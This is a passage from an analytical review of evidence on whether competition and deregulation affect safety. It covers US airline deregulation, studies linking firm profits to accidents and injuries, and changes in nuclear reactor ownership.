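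Even the full 71% fall doesn't show that maintenance was as good as before, because better-designed aircraft also break down less. Oster and Zorn didn't try to separate failures caused by poor maintenance from other failures. With the old maintenance practices, the fall might have been 75%. Data on weather and seat-belt accidents can't settle this, because they don't show how much more reliable the equipment had become.

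The later figures are less favorable. Bier and colleagues cite a 1992 book by Oster, Zorn and John Strong, which reported that equipment-failure accidents were about 50% more frequent in 1986–88 than in 1979–85, and pilot-error accidents were twice as frequent. Both rates were still lower than before deregulation. The increases could be a delayed effect of rapid growth, which led airlines to hire less experienced pilots. But at about 5 million flights a year, each increase would mean only about three extra accidents in three years, and chance could explain much of that.

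### Engine overhauls

Kennet (1993), in *Did Deregulation Affect Aircraft Engine Maintenance?*, found that airlines ran their engines for longer between overhauls after deregulation, without more shutdowns in flight. One of the two engine types he studied became less likely to shut down. His data covered 1964 to 1988 and included around 100 shutdowns, far more than the number of accidents that engine failures cause. He followed the same engines through both periods, so the arrival of new engines can't explain the result.

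In a second paper, *A structural model of aircraft engine maintenance*, Kennet (1994) modeled an airline that weighs the cost of an overhaul against the risk of running the engine until it fails. The model fitted what airlines did after deregulation but not what they did before. This is consistent with the suspicion of Alfred Kahn, the economist who led the deregulation effort, that regulated airlines provided too much quality or provided it wastefully. If so, airlines could cut maintenance without making flying more dangerous.

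However, Kennet still compared years before and after 1978. Engineers were learning more about which maintenance was useful, so airlines might have lengthened the intervals even without deregulation. Engines may also make maintenance under deregulation look better than it was for other parts of the aircraft. An engine shutdown is immediately expensive, so even an airline that cared only about profit would try to prevent it. That airline would have less reason to worry about slow corrosion in an airframe it planned to return to a leasing company.

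There is some evidence that maintenance got worse in ways that would not show up in engine histories or accident counts. Eastern Airlines was fined $9.5 million for maintenance violations in 1985 and 1986, and later admitted some of the charges that its staff had falsified records and put improperly maintained planes into service. Investigators attributed no accidents to these violations. Eastern's financial weakness and labor disputes had started before deregulation, so this case doesn't clearly show the effect of competition.

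### The study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

When US states began opening their electricity markets, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wanted to know how this might affect reactor safety. Bier and colleagues looked for lessons in US aviation, US railroads and British nuclear power, which had been deregulated or privatized earlier. They left out telecommunications, where safety is a secondary concern, and trucking, which is less centralized and less technically sophisticated than nuclear power.

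For each industry, they reviewed published research and interviewed people from companies, unions and safety regulators, but did no statistical analysis of their own. The commission was mainly interested in possible harms, and the first interviewees suggested others to talk to. The study is therefore more useful for identifying ways safety could deteriorate than for estimating how often it did.

Bier and colleagues emphasize that governments did not deregulate safety in any of the three industries. The airlines and railroads had better safety records after economic deregulation. Railroads increased their annual capital spending on track almost fivefold while cutting their workforce roughly in half. In Britain, competition made nuclear managers focus more on reliable hardware and following the rules, because shutdowns had become costly. Companies seemed to maintain safety best where it also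 helped them earn money.

The problems mostly involved organizations that were changing quickly. After USAir merged with two other airlines, its rate of pilot deviations, meaning actions that might violate regulations, roughly doubled, then fell gradually over the next five years. British regulators worried that nuclear companies had cut too many staff and become too dependent on contractors, and began requiring companies to analyze the safety effects of staff cuts before making them.

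Bier and colleagues then list conditions that may have hidden or offset harm from deregulation:

- In aviation, safety technology and training had been improving for decades.
- Railroads became more profitable, largely because they could abandon routes that lost money, and their safety regulator became more active at about the same time.
- British nuclear companies received large subsidies after privatization, and their regulator hired staff in advance to handle the extra work.

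They warn against expecting the same results at US reactors, partly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had cut its own staff from more than 3,300 in 1993 to about 2,800 in 2000.

This list is useful for prediction, but it doesn't show that deregulation was harmful. Deregulation improved the railroads' finances, as Bier and colleagues acknowledge. That benefit belongs in an assessment of whether rail deregulation improved safety, but not in a prediction about reactors, because reactor owners had no money-losing railway lines to abandon. The list also leaves out unfavorable conditions. Airlines had to cope with the controllers' strike and a shortage of inspectors, which would have made deregulation look worse than it was.

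### Deaths in the air and on the road

Savage reached a very different conclusion by also counting road deaths. He separately estimated how several consequences of deregulation affected annual deaths.

| Consequence of deregulation | Change in deaths per year | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New jet airlines | +1.3 | A 50% higher accident rate on 145,000 flights a year |
| Airlines in financial trouble | +2.5 | A 14.8% higher accident rate, taken from Rose, on 960,000 flights a year |
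| Commuter planes replacing jets | +5.2 to +8 | Between 89 and 136 extra deaths since 1980, depending on how many passengers switched |
| People flying instead of driving | −205 to −307 | A statistical model of intercity driving from 1965 to 1988 |

The first three rows add up to 9 to 12 extra aviation deaths a year, compared with 200 to 300 lives saved on the roads. The road estimate comes from Savage's work with Lance Bylow. They calculated that deregulation had lowered fares by 8.6% and increased flights by 6.7%, and that this reduced driving by 2.2%. They then allowed for the higher death rate on rural roads and for how people who fly tend to be safer drivers than average.

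Both parts of the calculation are rough. The aviation figure is a sum of assumed differences in risk, and it leaves out any harm from congestion or weaker inspection. Savage also thought luck partly explained why airlines close to failure had no major fatal crashes in the early 1980s. The road figure relies on 24 years of annual data, in which it is also hard to separate the effect of deregulation from everything else that changed. Still, even with his highest aviation figure and his lowest road figure, deregulation would have increased total deaths only if the estimate of lives saved on the roads were about 17 times too high.

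This is a strong argument that deregulation reduced deaths, but much weaker evidence that competition does or doesn't make companies careless. Cheaper fares would have led people to fly instead of drive even if every airline had become slightly more dangerous. Passengers who would have flown anyway would then have faced the extra risk without the safety gained by switching from driving.

Within aviation, too, the conclusion depends on the measure. Savage found that deaths per passenger-mile stayed on their 1960–78 trend until a series of bad crashes in 1994–96, although accidents per departure had risen above their own trend. The measures differ partly because the average journey lengthened from 825 to 990 miles. Most of the danger is in takeoff and landing, so longer journeys could reduce deaths per mile by about 17% without any improvement in safety.

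For the largest airlines, Oster and Zorn found that the rate of serious-injury accidents per departure fell by 64% after deregulation, while passenger deaths rose from 0.36 to 0.38 per million boardings. A few crashes can dominate death rates. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports that the worldwide fatality risk rose from 0.06 per million flights in 2024 to 0.17 in 2025, when two crashes accounted for over 77% of the deaths on board.

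### How reassuring the record is

Supporters of deregulation have a good case. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, points out that air travel in 1988 was 41% above its pre-deregulation trend, with no apparent harm to safety. The industry was also short of controllers and inspectors for much of this time, and many airlines were losing money. If competition had been a major threat to safety, the harm should have been easiest to see in these years.

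The more detailed evidence mostly agrees, as neither the causes of accidents up to 1985 nor the engine records show clear harm. Bier and colleagues also cite a finding that airlines' insurance costs fell after deregulation, which is relevant because insurers lose money if they overlook a growing danger.

Data from later decades make a large delayed effect of deregulation look less likely. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB Data Show Significant Drop in Accident Rates* (2020), US airlines' fatal accident rate since 2001 has dropped to one per 16.3 million flight hours. But we can attribute less of the safety record to the 1978 deregulation law as time passes.

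The reassuring evidence applies to the whole package of changes, in an industry where the government kept setting and enforcing safety standards. Before 1978, many airlines also had internal rules stricter than the FAA's, and Bier and colleagues suggest that they could relax some of these without causing noticeably more accidents. Airlines may have been able to use up that safety margin only once, so a second round of cuts might be more harmful.

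Rose herself called the industry totals a weak test. She expected to learn more by comparing individual airlines, because in any given year they shared the same air traffic control system and had access to much the same technology, but their profits differed greatly.

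## Does low profit cause accidents, or do accidents cause low profit?

In her 1987 paper, Rose found no relation between the airline industry's overall profits and its accident rate. But when she compared individual airlines in her 1990 study, she found that they tended to have more accidents after less profitable years.

For each of 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986, Rose related the number of accidents in a year to the airline's operating margin in the year before:

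expected accidents = departures × e^(β × last year's margin + other factors)

The other factors were the average length of flights, the airline's experience, its share of international flights, and whether it was based in Alaska. Rose also included a separate term for each year, which removes the effect of anything that affected all the airlines equally, such as better radar.

Her estimate of β was −0.969, with a standard error of 0.537. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) went with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that would be a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% fewer accidents to about 1% more, so the result falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The estimate for fatal accidents was larger and statistically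 significant. A margin 5 percentage points higher went with over 15% fewer fatal accidents.

### Four explanations

Profits and accidents could be related for at least four reasons, and only one of them implies that giving an airline more money would make it safer.

| Explanation | Accidents at less profitable airlines | Would a cash windfall reduce accidents? |
|---|---|---|
| Airlines short of money spend less on safety | More | Yes |
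| Accidents cost money | More | No |
| Good managers deliver both profit and safety | More | No |
| Safety spending lowers current profit | Fewer | No |

Cohn and Deryugina (2018), in *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills*, use a simple model to explain why a lack of money might matter. A firm can pay for prevention with its own cash or raise money from outside, which becomes more expensive the more it raises. It keeps spending on prevention until:

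expected damage avoided by one more dollar of prevention = 1 + extra cost of raising that dollar

If the last dollar a firm raises costs it an extra 20 cents, the firm will reject any safety measure that saves it less than $1.20 per dollar spent. When the firm loses cash, it has to raise more from outside, so this threshold rises and the firm does less to prevent accidents. Expansion and safety draw on the same cash, so the model also predicts more accidents at firms with attractive opportunities to grow.

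Accidents could also cause low profit. An airline that crashes a plane may face repairs, damage claims, higher insurance premiums and lost bookings, and airlines' share prices fall after fatal crashes. Good management could also explain the link between profit and safety if well-organized airlines both waste less money and make fewer mistakes.

Safety spending reduces current profit, so an airline that postpones repairs looks more profitable this year and may have more accidents next year. This could hide a real tendency for airlines in financial trouble to become more dangerous.

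### Why using last year's profit is not enough

Rose used the previous year's margin because this year's accidents can't have reduced last year's profit. Pérez-Granja, Pérez-Sánchez and Pérez-Rodríguez (2024), in *Assessing economic performance and aviation accidents*, write that using lagged profits eliminates reverse causality. That claim is too strong, because some airlines may be more dangerous than others year after year, and their earlier accidents could have reduced last year's profit.

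Suppose profit has no effect on safety. Of 200 airlines, half have a 40% chance of an accident each year and the other half have a 10% chance. No airline has more than one accident a year. An accident always makes that year's margin low, and nothing else does.

| This year's margin | More dangerous airlines | Safer airlines | Accidents next year | Accidents per airline next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
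| Low | 40 | 10 | 40 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.1 = 17 | 0.34 |
| High | 60 | 90 | 60 × 0.4 + 90 × 0.1 = 33 | 0.22 |

Airlines have 55% more accidents after low-margin years, even though none of them cut safety spending. A low margin means the airline had an accident that year, so it is more likely to be one of the dangerous airlines.

Fixed effects solve this version of the problem by comparing each airline with its own average. The dangerous airlines have a 40% chance of an accident after both good and bad years, and the safer ones always have a 10% chance, so the comparison would correctly show no effect of profit.

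Fixed effects no longer work if an airline's hazard changes over time. Suppose every airline has a hazard of 40% in some years and 10% in others, with a 10% chance each year of switching between the two. Over a long period, all airlines have the same average hazard, so there are no permanent differences to remove. Yet airlines would average 0.32 accidents in the year after a low margin and 0.23 in the year after a high one.

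Fixed effects can also introduce bias when accidents reduce profits. Suppose an airline with a constant hazard has five accidents in 21 years, never more than one a year. Its accident rate in the other 20 years is 0.20 if a given year had an accident and 0.25 if it did not. Because accidents lower margins, low-margin years therefore seem to make the airline safer. The bias is smaller for airlines with more accidents, and the average airline in Rose's data had about 28. It would also have made her estimate too weak.

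Airlines' reactions to accidents could have a similar effect. *Financial condition, safety investment and accident propensity in the US airline industry* (Wang, Hofer and Dresner, 2013) allows for accidents affecting safety spending as well as spending affecting accidents. According to a summary by Pérez-Granja and colleagues, airlines spent more on safety after accidents, and higher spending was associated with fewer accidents. An accident could therefore be followed by both lower profits and safer flying.

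### How well Rose's result holds up

Rose's result grew when she added fixed effects. It should have shrunk if permanent differences in management explained it. The table shows her estimates by airline size, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Airlines, by departures per year | Number of airlines | β without fixed effects | β with fixed effects | Extra accidents after a 5-point fall in margin, with fixed effects |
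|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (under 75,000) | 15 | −2.282 (1.878) | −2.777 (0.943) | 15% |
| Medium (75,000 to 225,000) | 14 | −0.853 (0.814) | −1.803 (0.637) | 9% |
| Large (over 225,000) | 6 | 0.017 (0.989) | −0.685 (0.580) | 3% |

Rose considers this strong evidence against the idea that some airlines simply have managers who are good at everything. She suggests that the largest airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the FAA may watch them more closely. But the differences between the size groups could be due to chance. The estimates also became more precise, which is odd because fixed effects discard much of the variation in the data, and the standard errors for flight length and international flights went up. This is a reason for some caution about the exact significance levels.

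Accident costs probably explain little of the result. In the example above, accidents alone determined profits, but real airlines are insured against most of the direct damage. The bookings they lost after fatal crashes came to only about 1% of a year's traffic. Suppose that every accident, fatal or not, cut that year's margin by a full percentage point. Rose found that one more accident than her model predicted in a year went with only 0.076 more than predicted in the next. Together these would produce a false effect of roughly:

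β = −(0.01 × 0.076) ÷ 0.076² ≈ −0.13

The 0.076 in the denominator is the standard deviation of the margin, and the two numbers match by coincidence. The calculation is crude, but −0.13 is only about one-seventh of Rose's estimate. A 1989 study by William Evans, which Rose cites, also suggests that accident costs explain little of the link between low profit and accidents. It covered 105 airlines and used the margin from the same year as the accidents, which accident costs should affect most, yet its estimate was nearly identical to hers.

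Changes in management are harder to rule out. A bad merger or a new chief executive could damage both profits and safety for several years, and fixed effects would not remove this. The weak persistence of accidents in Rose's data does not do much to rule it out either. In the example with drifting hazards, the persistence figure would be only about 0.10, yet accidents were about 40% more common after low-margin years.

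Rose's estimates for the separate periods were also too imprecise to show whether profits mattered more once airlines were free to compete.

### Later studies of airlines

Researchers have since found the same correlation outside the United States. Fardnia, Kaspereit and colleagues (2020) studied 110 airlines in 26 countries and found that the more profitable ones had fewer accidents. *Reducing airline accident risk and saving lives* reports a similar result for 372 airlines in 70 countries. These findings make it less likely that Rose's result was a fluke, but management quality could explain the correlation in other countries too.

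The American evidence has become less consistent. Pérez-Granja and colleagues examined quarterly data on 94 US airlines from 1991 to 2018. In their basic Poisson model with fixed effects, the coefficient on the previous quarter's margin was +0.970, which was statistically significant and almost the same size as Rose's but with the opposite sign. Taken at face value, this result means that airlines had more accidents after more profitable quarters.

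They attribute this to the large number of quarters with no accidents, and prefer a model that separates the chance of having any accident from the number of accidents. In that model, profitable airlines were less likely to have an accident but had more accidents when they had any. This combination is strange, and only 8% of the airline-quarters with an accident had more than one. Another possible explanation is that cutting maintenance raises profits at first and causes accidents later, which would be more visible in quarterly data. The accounts may also be a problem, because margins average 3.7% of costs but the highest is about 5,000%, and a few such values could distort the estimate.

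The relation between profit and accidents may also not be linear. Madsen's study, which covered 915 accidents according to BYU, compared airlines' profits with their own targets. *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance* (Stamolampros, 2022) reports that the study found the highest accident rates at airlines close to their targets, and lower rates at those far above or below. This suggests that managers cut corners when doing so might be enough to reach a target. If so, the least profitable airlines are not necessarily the most dangerous.

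Stamolampros used the price of jet fuel, a cause of financial pressure that airlines don't control. From 1990 to 2014, a 10% rise in the price was followed three months later by 8% to 9% more accidents and serious incidents. Neither an airline's managers nor its accidents could have caused the rise in fuel prices, so using them avoids two of the main problems with comparing profits.

However, the effect looks too large. Fuel accounts for 20% to 30% of airlines' operating costs, so a 10% price rise would reduce margins by 2 to 3 percentage points if airlines passed none of it on to passengers. That should cause only 2% to 3% more accidents by Rose's main estimate. Expensive fuel might affect safety in other ways, such as planes carrying less reserve fuel, but the estimate could also be exaggerated. It was statistically significant only with the three-month delay. Fuel prices also rise for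 every airline at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison.

### Outside shocks in other industries

The best evidence that money itself affects safety comes from other industries, where some events changed the finances of certain firms but not of similar ones. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, studied injuries at about 25,000 American workplaces from 2002 to 2009. Firms with more cash flow had fewer injuries, but this relation disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw added fixed effects for each workplace, which suggests that it came from lasting differences between workplaces. Even with these fixed effects, a one-standard-deviation increase in debt was associated with 5.6% more injuries the following year.

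They then used three outside shocks:

- In 2004, the US government let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. This gave a windfall to firms that had such profits.
- Credit markets froze in August 2007, which hurt firms that happened to have a lot of debt coming due.
- Oil prices rose and fell sharply, changing the cash available to oil companies' other businesses.

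In each case, Cohn and Wardlaw compared affected workplaces with similar but less affected ones. Injuries generally fell when firms gained cash and rose when they lost it, especially at firms with more debt. A one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow reduced injuries by roughly 8% to 12%. Each test has weaknesses. The oil test, for example, included only 150 affected workplaces from 19 firms. But the three events were unrelated and affected mostly different firms, so under a rival explanation the same pattern would have to have arisen by coincidence in all three.

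Cohn and Deryugina found something similar for spills of oil and other hazardous materials. A one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow was associated with about 2% fewer spills that year and about 3% fewer the next. Spills were not related to the firm's cash flow in later years, though they probably would be if they did lasting damage to its finances. Spills caused by workers' mistakes were related to cash flow in the same year, while those caused by equipment failure were related to cash flow in the previous year. This makes sense if overworked staff soon make mistakes but neglected equipment takes time to fail.

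Cohn and Deryugina also used the tax holiday and the credit freeze. Spills fell in the second and third years after firms gained money and rose over the same period after firms lost it. These effects were considerably larger than the ordinary correlation suggests, but less precise. In a version revised in June 2026, they report that spills changed in absolute terms as well as relative to the comparison firms.

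Studies with strong research designs can still reach opposite results. Loan contracts often require a firm to keep some financial measure above a threshold, and a firm that falls just below it gives its lenders more control. Firms just above and just below the threshold should otherwise be similar. Chatterjee, Hass and Hribar (2023), in *Debt Covenant Violations and Employee Safety*, compared such firms and found that injuries increased after firms fell below the threshold. *From debt breaches to employee safety* uses the same kind of comparison and reports a substantial decrease in injuries.

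Neither study isolates the effect of a cash shortage, because lenders can use their power either to demand cuts or to insist on more careful management. Both studies suggest that workers' bargaining power matters. In the first, injuries rose more where unions were less active, and in the second, they fell more where employees had a stronger position. This may partly explain why the studies conflict, but it doesn't resolve the conflict.

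### Low profit is not the same as competition

Even if low profits cause accidents, the effect of competition on safety depends on how much it reduces profits. That is one reason Rose writes that her finding "does not argue for or against economic deregulation."

By her main estimate, competition would have to cut margins by about 19 percentage points to cause 20% more accidents through lower profits. For small airlines, a cut of about 7 points would be enough under the fixed-effects estimate. So lower profits could matter for weak airlines in a price war, but they seem unlikely to cause a big increase in accidents across the industry.

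The reason for the low profits matters too. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) studied US metal mines, whose revenues depend on world prices that no single mine controls. A higher price gives a mine more money for safety equipment, but it also means the mine loses more revenue for every hour it spends on training or repairs instead of producing metal.

The incentive to produce was stronger. When the price of a mine's metal rose by 1%, injuries per full-time worker rose by 0.15% and violations of safety rules by 0.13%. Charles and colleagues then looked at mines whose parent company also owned mines producing other metals. When the price of those other metals rose, the parent company had more cash but the original mines had no new reason to hurry, and their injury rates fell.

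This helps explain why companies with more cash can be safer even though injuries tend to rise in economic booms. It also complicates the argument that competition harms safety by reducing profits. If competition lowers prices, firms have less cash but also less to gain from rushing production. In the mines, lower prices meant fewer injuries overall. Airlines may be different, since an airline that loses money on each ticket may try to fly its planes more hours to cover its fixed costs.

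A more direct approach is to study a change in competition itself. Islam, Loriot and Rahman (2025), in *The impact of product market competition on workplace safety*, found that violations of workplace safety standards increased when cuts in import tariffs exposed firms to more foreign rivals. Pressure from stock analysts strengthened the effect, and unions weakened it. Stamolampros also found fewer airline accidents and incidents when the industry became more concentrated, but that result was not significant at the 5% level.

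The tariff study is better evidence about competition than any correlation between profits and accidents. But it measured violations, not injuries, and the two don't always rise and fall together. Cohn and Wardlaw found more injuries at firms with more debt, but they mention an earlier study that found fewer violations at such firms. Tariff cuts can also drive firms out of business, so some of the increase in violations could reflect which firms survived rather than changes within firms.

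## Which firms enter, leave or are sold: new airlines and US nuclear reactors

Competition changes both which firms exist and how they behave, and an industry's accident rate reflects both. Suppose ten airlines make the same number of flights. Eight have 2 accidents per million flights and the other two have 7, so the industry's rate is 3. A price war then bankrupts the two more dangerous airlines and leads the other eight to cut corners on safety, which raises their rate to 2.4. The industry's rate has fallen by 20% even though every surviving airline has become 20% more dangerous.

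New firms can have the opposite effect. If they are less safe than the old ones, the industry's accident rate will rise even if no existing firm changes. Passengers care about the overall rate, whatever its cause. But someone who wants to know whether competition makes firms careless has to separate changes within firms from changes in which firms are operating.

### New airlines after 1978

The strongest evidence against the new airlines comes from Mary Higgins and Arnold Barnett, who had helped write the 1979 comparison of airline records. In 1989 they published another paper called *Airline Safety*. It estimates the chance that a passenger who picks a flight and a seat at random will be killed:

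death risk per flight = sum over all crashes of (passengers killed ÷ passengers aboard) ÷ number of flights

Rose's 1991 review reports the paper's estimates of this risk in 1979–86 as 1 in 11.8 million on established US airlines and 1 in 870,000 on 19 new ones, a ratio of almost 14. The paper's own summary gives a ratio of twelve, probably because it uses the established airlines' record since 1977.

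The new airlines made only about 5% of flights, but they raised the average risk across all airlines by about 60%, to 1 in 7.4 million. Barnett and Higgins say that this cut the recent progress in safety by nearly half. That is true if progress is measured in flights per death, which rose by 4.9 million from 2.5 million in 1971–78, and would have risen by 9.3 million without the new airlines. The difference is much smaller if progress is measured as the fall in risk, which was 66% and would have been 79%.

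Higgins had compiled similar data for her 1987 master's thesis at MIT, also called *Airline Safety*. It covers 17 new airlines, and their poor record comes from three crashes:

- In January 1982, an Air Florida jet crashed on takeoff, killing 70 of its 74 passengers.
- Ten days later, an accident on landing killed 2 of the 196 passengers on a World Airways jet.
- In September 1985, a Midwest Express jet crashed on takeoff, killing all 31 passengers.

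70/74 + 2/196 + 31/31 = 1.956  
1.956 ÷ 1.67 million flights = 1 in 855,000

Higgins calculated that if the new airlines had been as safe as the established ones, they would have had two or more major crashes only about 1% of the time. This calculation treats the established airlines' risk as known exactly, although it was estimated from only four major crashes in 1977–86. If all six major crashes had instead fallen at random across both groups' flights, the new airlines would have had at least two of them about 2% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the new airlines' risk to the established airlines' risk runs from 1.1 to about 80.

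That is fairly strong evidence for this subject, where even a lopsided split of crashes between airlines is unlikely to be statistically significant (Czerwinski and Barnett, 2006). However, Savage writes that the Air Florida crash first made people worry about inexperienced new airlines, and a crash that suggested a hypothesis shouldn't also be used to test it. Excluding that crash, the new airlines had one major crash, and there was about a 15% chance of at least one even if they were as safe as the other airlines.

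Only 3 of the 19 new airlines had any passenger deaths, but this doesn't show that the danger came from a few bad airlines, because most of them made too few flights for a clean record to mean much. If all 17 airlines in the thesis had shared the same risk of 1 in 855,000, we would expect only one or two of them to have had a major crash. Even People Express, by far the largest with about 523,000 flights, would have had a better than even chance of avoiding one.

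### Who counts as new

Air Florida had flown within Florida before deregulation, but Higgins counted it as a new airline because its traffic had since grown more than fivefold. She left out three other airlines that had operated within a single state, including Southwest, because they had grown less. Without Air Florida, the new airlines' risk would have been about 7 times that of the established airlines instead of 12 times.

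Rose questions the inclusion of World, which had flown charters before deregulation. She asks whether it belongs with People Express, which started from nothing, or with Pacific Southwest, which had flown within California since 1948. Leaving out World would make the new airlines look slightly worse by this measure, because its crash killed only 1% of the passengers. If each fatal accident counted equally, leaving out World would remove one of only three accidents.

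Higgins also left out the December 1985 crash of an Arrow Air jet, because it was on a military charter and she studied scheduled flights. Including it would have cut the probability in her test from about 1% to about 0.1%. But a fair comparison would then have to include all the charter flights that landed safely.

Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler, who compared 25 new airlines with 20 established ones, defined "new" differently. As Savage describes, they counted Braniff and Continental as new because both had been through bankruptcy. They also classified Southwest as new but Pacific Southwest as established.

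| Study | Airlines counted as new | Measure | New airlines compared with established ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Higgins | 19 "jet children" of deregulation | Death risk per flight, 1979–86 | 12 to 14 times as high |
| Oster and Zorn | Wholly new airlines and former charter and single-state airlines | Fatal accidents per departure, 1979–85 | 4 times as high |
| Oster and Zorn | The same group | All accidents per departure, 1979–85 | No significant difference |
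| Kanafani and Keeler | 25 airlines, including two reorganized after bankruptcy | All accidents, 1982–85 | Higher, but not significantly |
| Evans | Several definitions, with similar results | All accidents, 1971–87 | Less than half as high |

### Fatal accidents or all accidents

Results seem to depend more on which outcome a study measures than on how it defines a new airline. William Evans's 1989 study found that new airlines had about 44% as many accidents per flight as established ones, other things equal. The result was much the same whether he counted only completely new airlines or also included those that had previously flown charters or within one state. He suggested that the FAA may have watched newly certified airlines more closely.

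This result is hard to reconcile with the highest estimates of new airlines' fatal accident rate. In 1979–85, established airlines had 2.42 accidents per million departures, of which 0.22, or about one in eleven, were fatal. If new airlines had 44% as many accidents, their rate would be about 1.06 per million. But Oster and Zorn put the new airlines' fatal accident rate at 0.90, which would mean that about 85% of their accidents were fatal. The comparison is rough because the two studies covered different years and airlines, and Evans adjusted for other differences. Still, such a high share suggests that at least one of the estimates is far off.

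Both patterns could be partly right for a less extreme reason. An inexperienced crew might be no more likely to have a minor accident but less able to stop an emergency from becoming a disaster. In her 1990 study, Rose found that experience had little or no effect on an airline's total accidents but a significant effect on fatal ones. Each additional billion miles that an airline had flown was associated with about 22% fewer fatal accidents. By that estimate, an airline with no experience would have about 60% more fatal accidents than one that had flown two billion miles, which is a serious difference but far smaller than a factor of twelve.

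Oster and Zorn also found that new airlines had 0.60 accidents per million departures from pilot error, compared with 0.16 for the largest established airlines. This difference fits the same explanation, though it must be based on a small number of accidents. Kanafani and Keeler found weak evidence that new airlines did well on two other measures, spending relatively more on maintenance and having fewer near midair collisions. Rose notes that the new airlines may just have reported fewer near collisions.

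The new airlines were probably somewhat more likely to have fatal crashes, but by much less than the headline ratio suggests. Oster (2012), a retrospective on deregulation, found no sign that they had a large effect on safety, though the small numbers made the effect difficult to assess.

### Airlines that disappeared

Of the 35 airlines in Rose's 1990 study, 11 left the industry before 1986, mostly through mergers or acquisitions, and nine began scheduled interstate service after 1978. She included the airlines that left, which avoids the worst kind of survivorship bias. If she had studied only the airlines still flying in 1986, she would have missed any that became unprofitable and dangerous and then closed.

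Airline closures may also bias Rose's estimate. She compared each year's accidents with the previous year's profit, so an airline that shut down after a very unprofitable year has no accident record for the year that followed. If such airlines would have become especially dangerous, her estimate understates how much low profits affect safety. Fixed effects can't correct this, since they only use the years in which an airline was flying. But passengers never faced this danger, because the airlines had closed. It would matter more in an industry where creditors or governments keep failing firms running.

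Mergers create a different problem, because the planes and crews usually keep flying under another name. Higgins combined the records of three airlines that became Republic in 1979. A 1977 crash by one of them, Southern Airways, is therefore counted against Republic, which did not yet exist. This is a reasonable way to keep the data consistent, but the airline that had the accident may have had different managers from the merged airline listed in the table.

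Some of the new airlines that disappeared had no passenger deaths in Higgins's data. Of these, Oster lists People Express and New York Air among the airlines that became part of Continental, Muse Air among those that became part of Southwest, and Jet America as part of Alaska Airlines. People Express and New York Air together had made 45% of all the new airlines' flights. A study that followed "new airlines" into the 1990s would therefore cover a mostly different group, which by then included ValuJet, one of whose planes caught fire and crashed near Miami in 1996.

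### How US reactors changed hands

Reactors are easier to study in this respect because most kept operating when their owners changed. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, Davis and Wolfram's study of reactor output, notes that very few reactors opened or closed during the relevant years. Researchers can therefore compare the same reactor before and after a sale, but selection may still bias the results if the reactors that utilities sold differed from those they kept.

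At the end of 1998, traditional utilities still owned every US reactor. State regulators set electricity rates that covered a utility's operating costs and gave it a return on its investments. If a reactor broke down, the utility ran more expensive plants instead, and the regulators usually let it recover the extra cost from customers. They could have refused when poor management was to blame, but poor management was hard to distinguish from bad luck. They also didn't want a refusal to look like pressure to put output ahead of safety.

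When states opened their electricity markets to competition, many regulators encouraged utilities to sell their power plants, because a company that owned both power plants and transmission lines might otherwise have used the lines to disadvantage its rivals. The sales also helped utilities recover money they had invested under the old system. Utilities sold 36 reactors between 1999 and 2002 and another 12 between 2004 and 2007, a total of 48 of the country's 103.

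The new owners sold power at market prices, so they had much more to lose from a shutdown. Davis and Wolfram use a typical wholesale price of $60 per megawatt-hour and a fuel cost of $7. On those figures, the owner of a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses about $1.3 million each day it is offline, because staffing and most other costs stay the same. They estimate that the sales, and the mergers that accompanied them, increased electricity production by over 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year, worth about $2.5 billion.

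When a plant was sold, it got a new owner and started earning market prices at once, and it often joined a larger group of reactors. By the time of the study, three companies controlled more than a third of US nuclear capacity. Davis and Wolfram found that this consolidation explained very little of the extra output. Some evidence suggests that the financial incentive can also work without a sale. In 1988, the owner of the Diablo Canyon plant in California began receiving a fixed payment for each kilowatt-hour, and the plant's output then rose substantially. Similar schemes elsewhere had mixed results.

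### Hausman's comparison

Higher output could have come at the expense of safety. Hausman tested for this with difference-in-differences:

effect of sale = (sold reactors after − before) − (unsold reactors after − before)

The second term removes changes that affected the whole industry equally, such as better equipment or stricter national rules. Hausman also allowed for differences between plants in technology and size. She studied four main outcomes, each of which could fall for reasons other than better safety.

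| Outcome | What it indicates | Another reason it could fall |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns and power changes | Equipment failures and operating errors | The owner keeps a reactor running when it should stop |
| Fires | Poor maintenance or housekeeping | Chance, since fires are rare |
| Escalated enforcement actions | Serious violations of safety rules | The regulator finds or penalizes fewer violations |
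| Workers' radiation exposure | How well the plant protects its staff | Shorter outages leave less time for work near the reactor |

All four fell at the sold reactors relative to the others. Hausman describes the individual estimates as noisy because the events are rare, but says they held up under different specifications. The improvement is more impressive because the sold reactors were running more, so more could have gone wrong. If the number of mishaps had stayed the same while output rose by 10%, mishaps per kilowatt-hour would still have fallen by 9%.

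Davis and Wolfram had reported that automatic shutdowns also became less frequent after the sales, though the decrease was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.09). Their estimate ruled out an increase of more than 5%.

If the new owners improved maintenance to avoid lost sales, as Hausman suggests, unplanned shutdowns are hard to interpret, because an owner who cared only about output would try to prevent them and might still neglect hazards that don't interrupt production. The results for fires and enforcement actions are therefore important evidence that the improvement went beyond preventing shutdowns, although none of the four outcomes directly measures the risk of a catastrophe.

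Hausman's explanation suggests another test. If owners improve safety to avoid losing sales, safety at sold reactors should improve most when electricity prices are high. An improvement that came only from better managers would depend less on the price.

### Were the sold reactors different beforehand?

Utilities did not pick reactors to sell at random. If they sold those that had recently performed badly, the reactors might have improved even without a sale, because an unusually bad result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one (regression to the mean).

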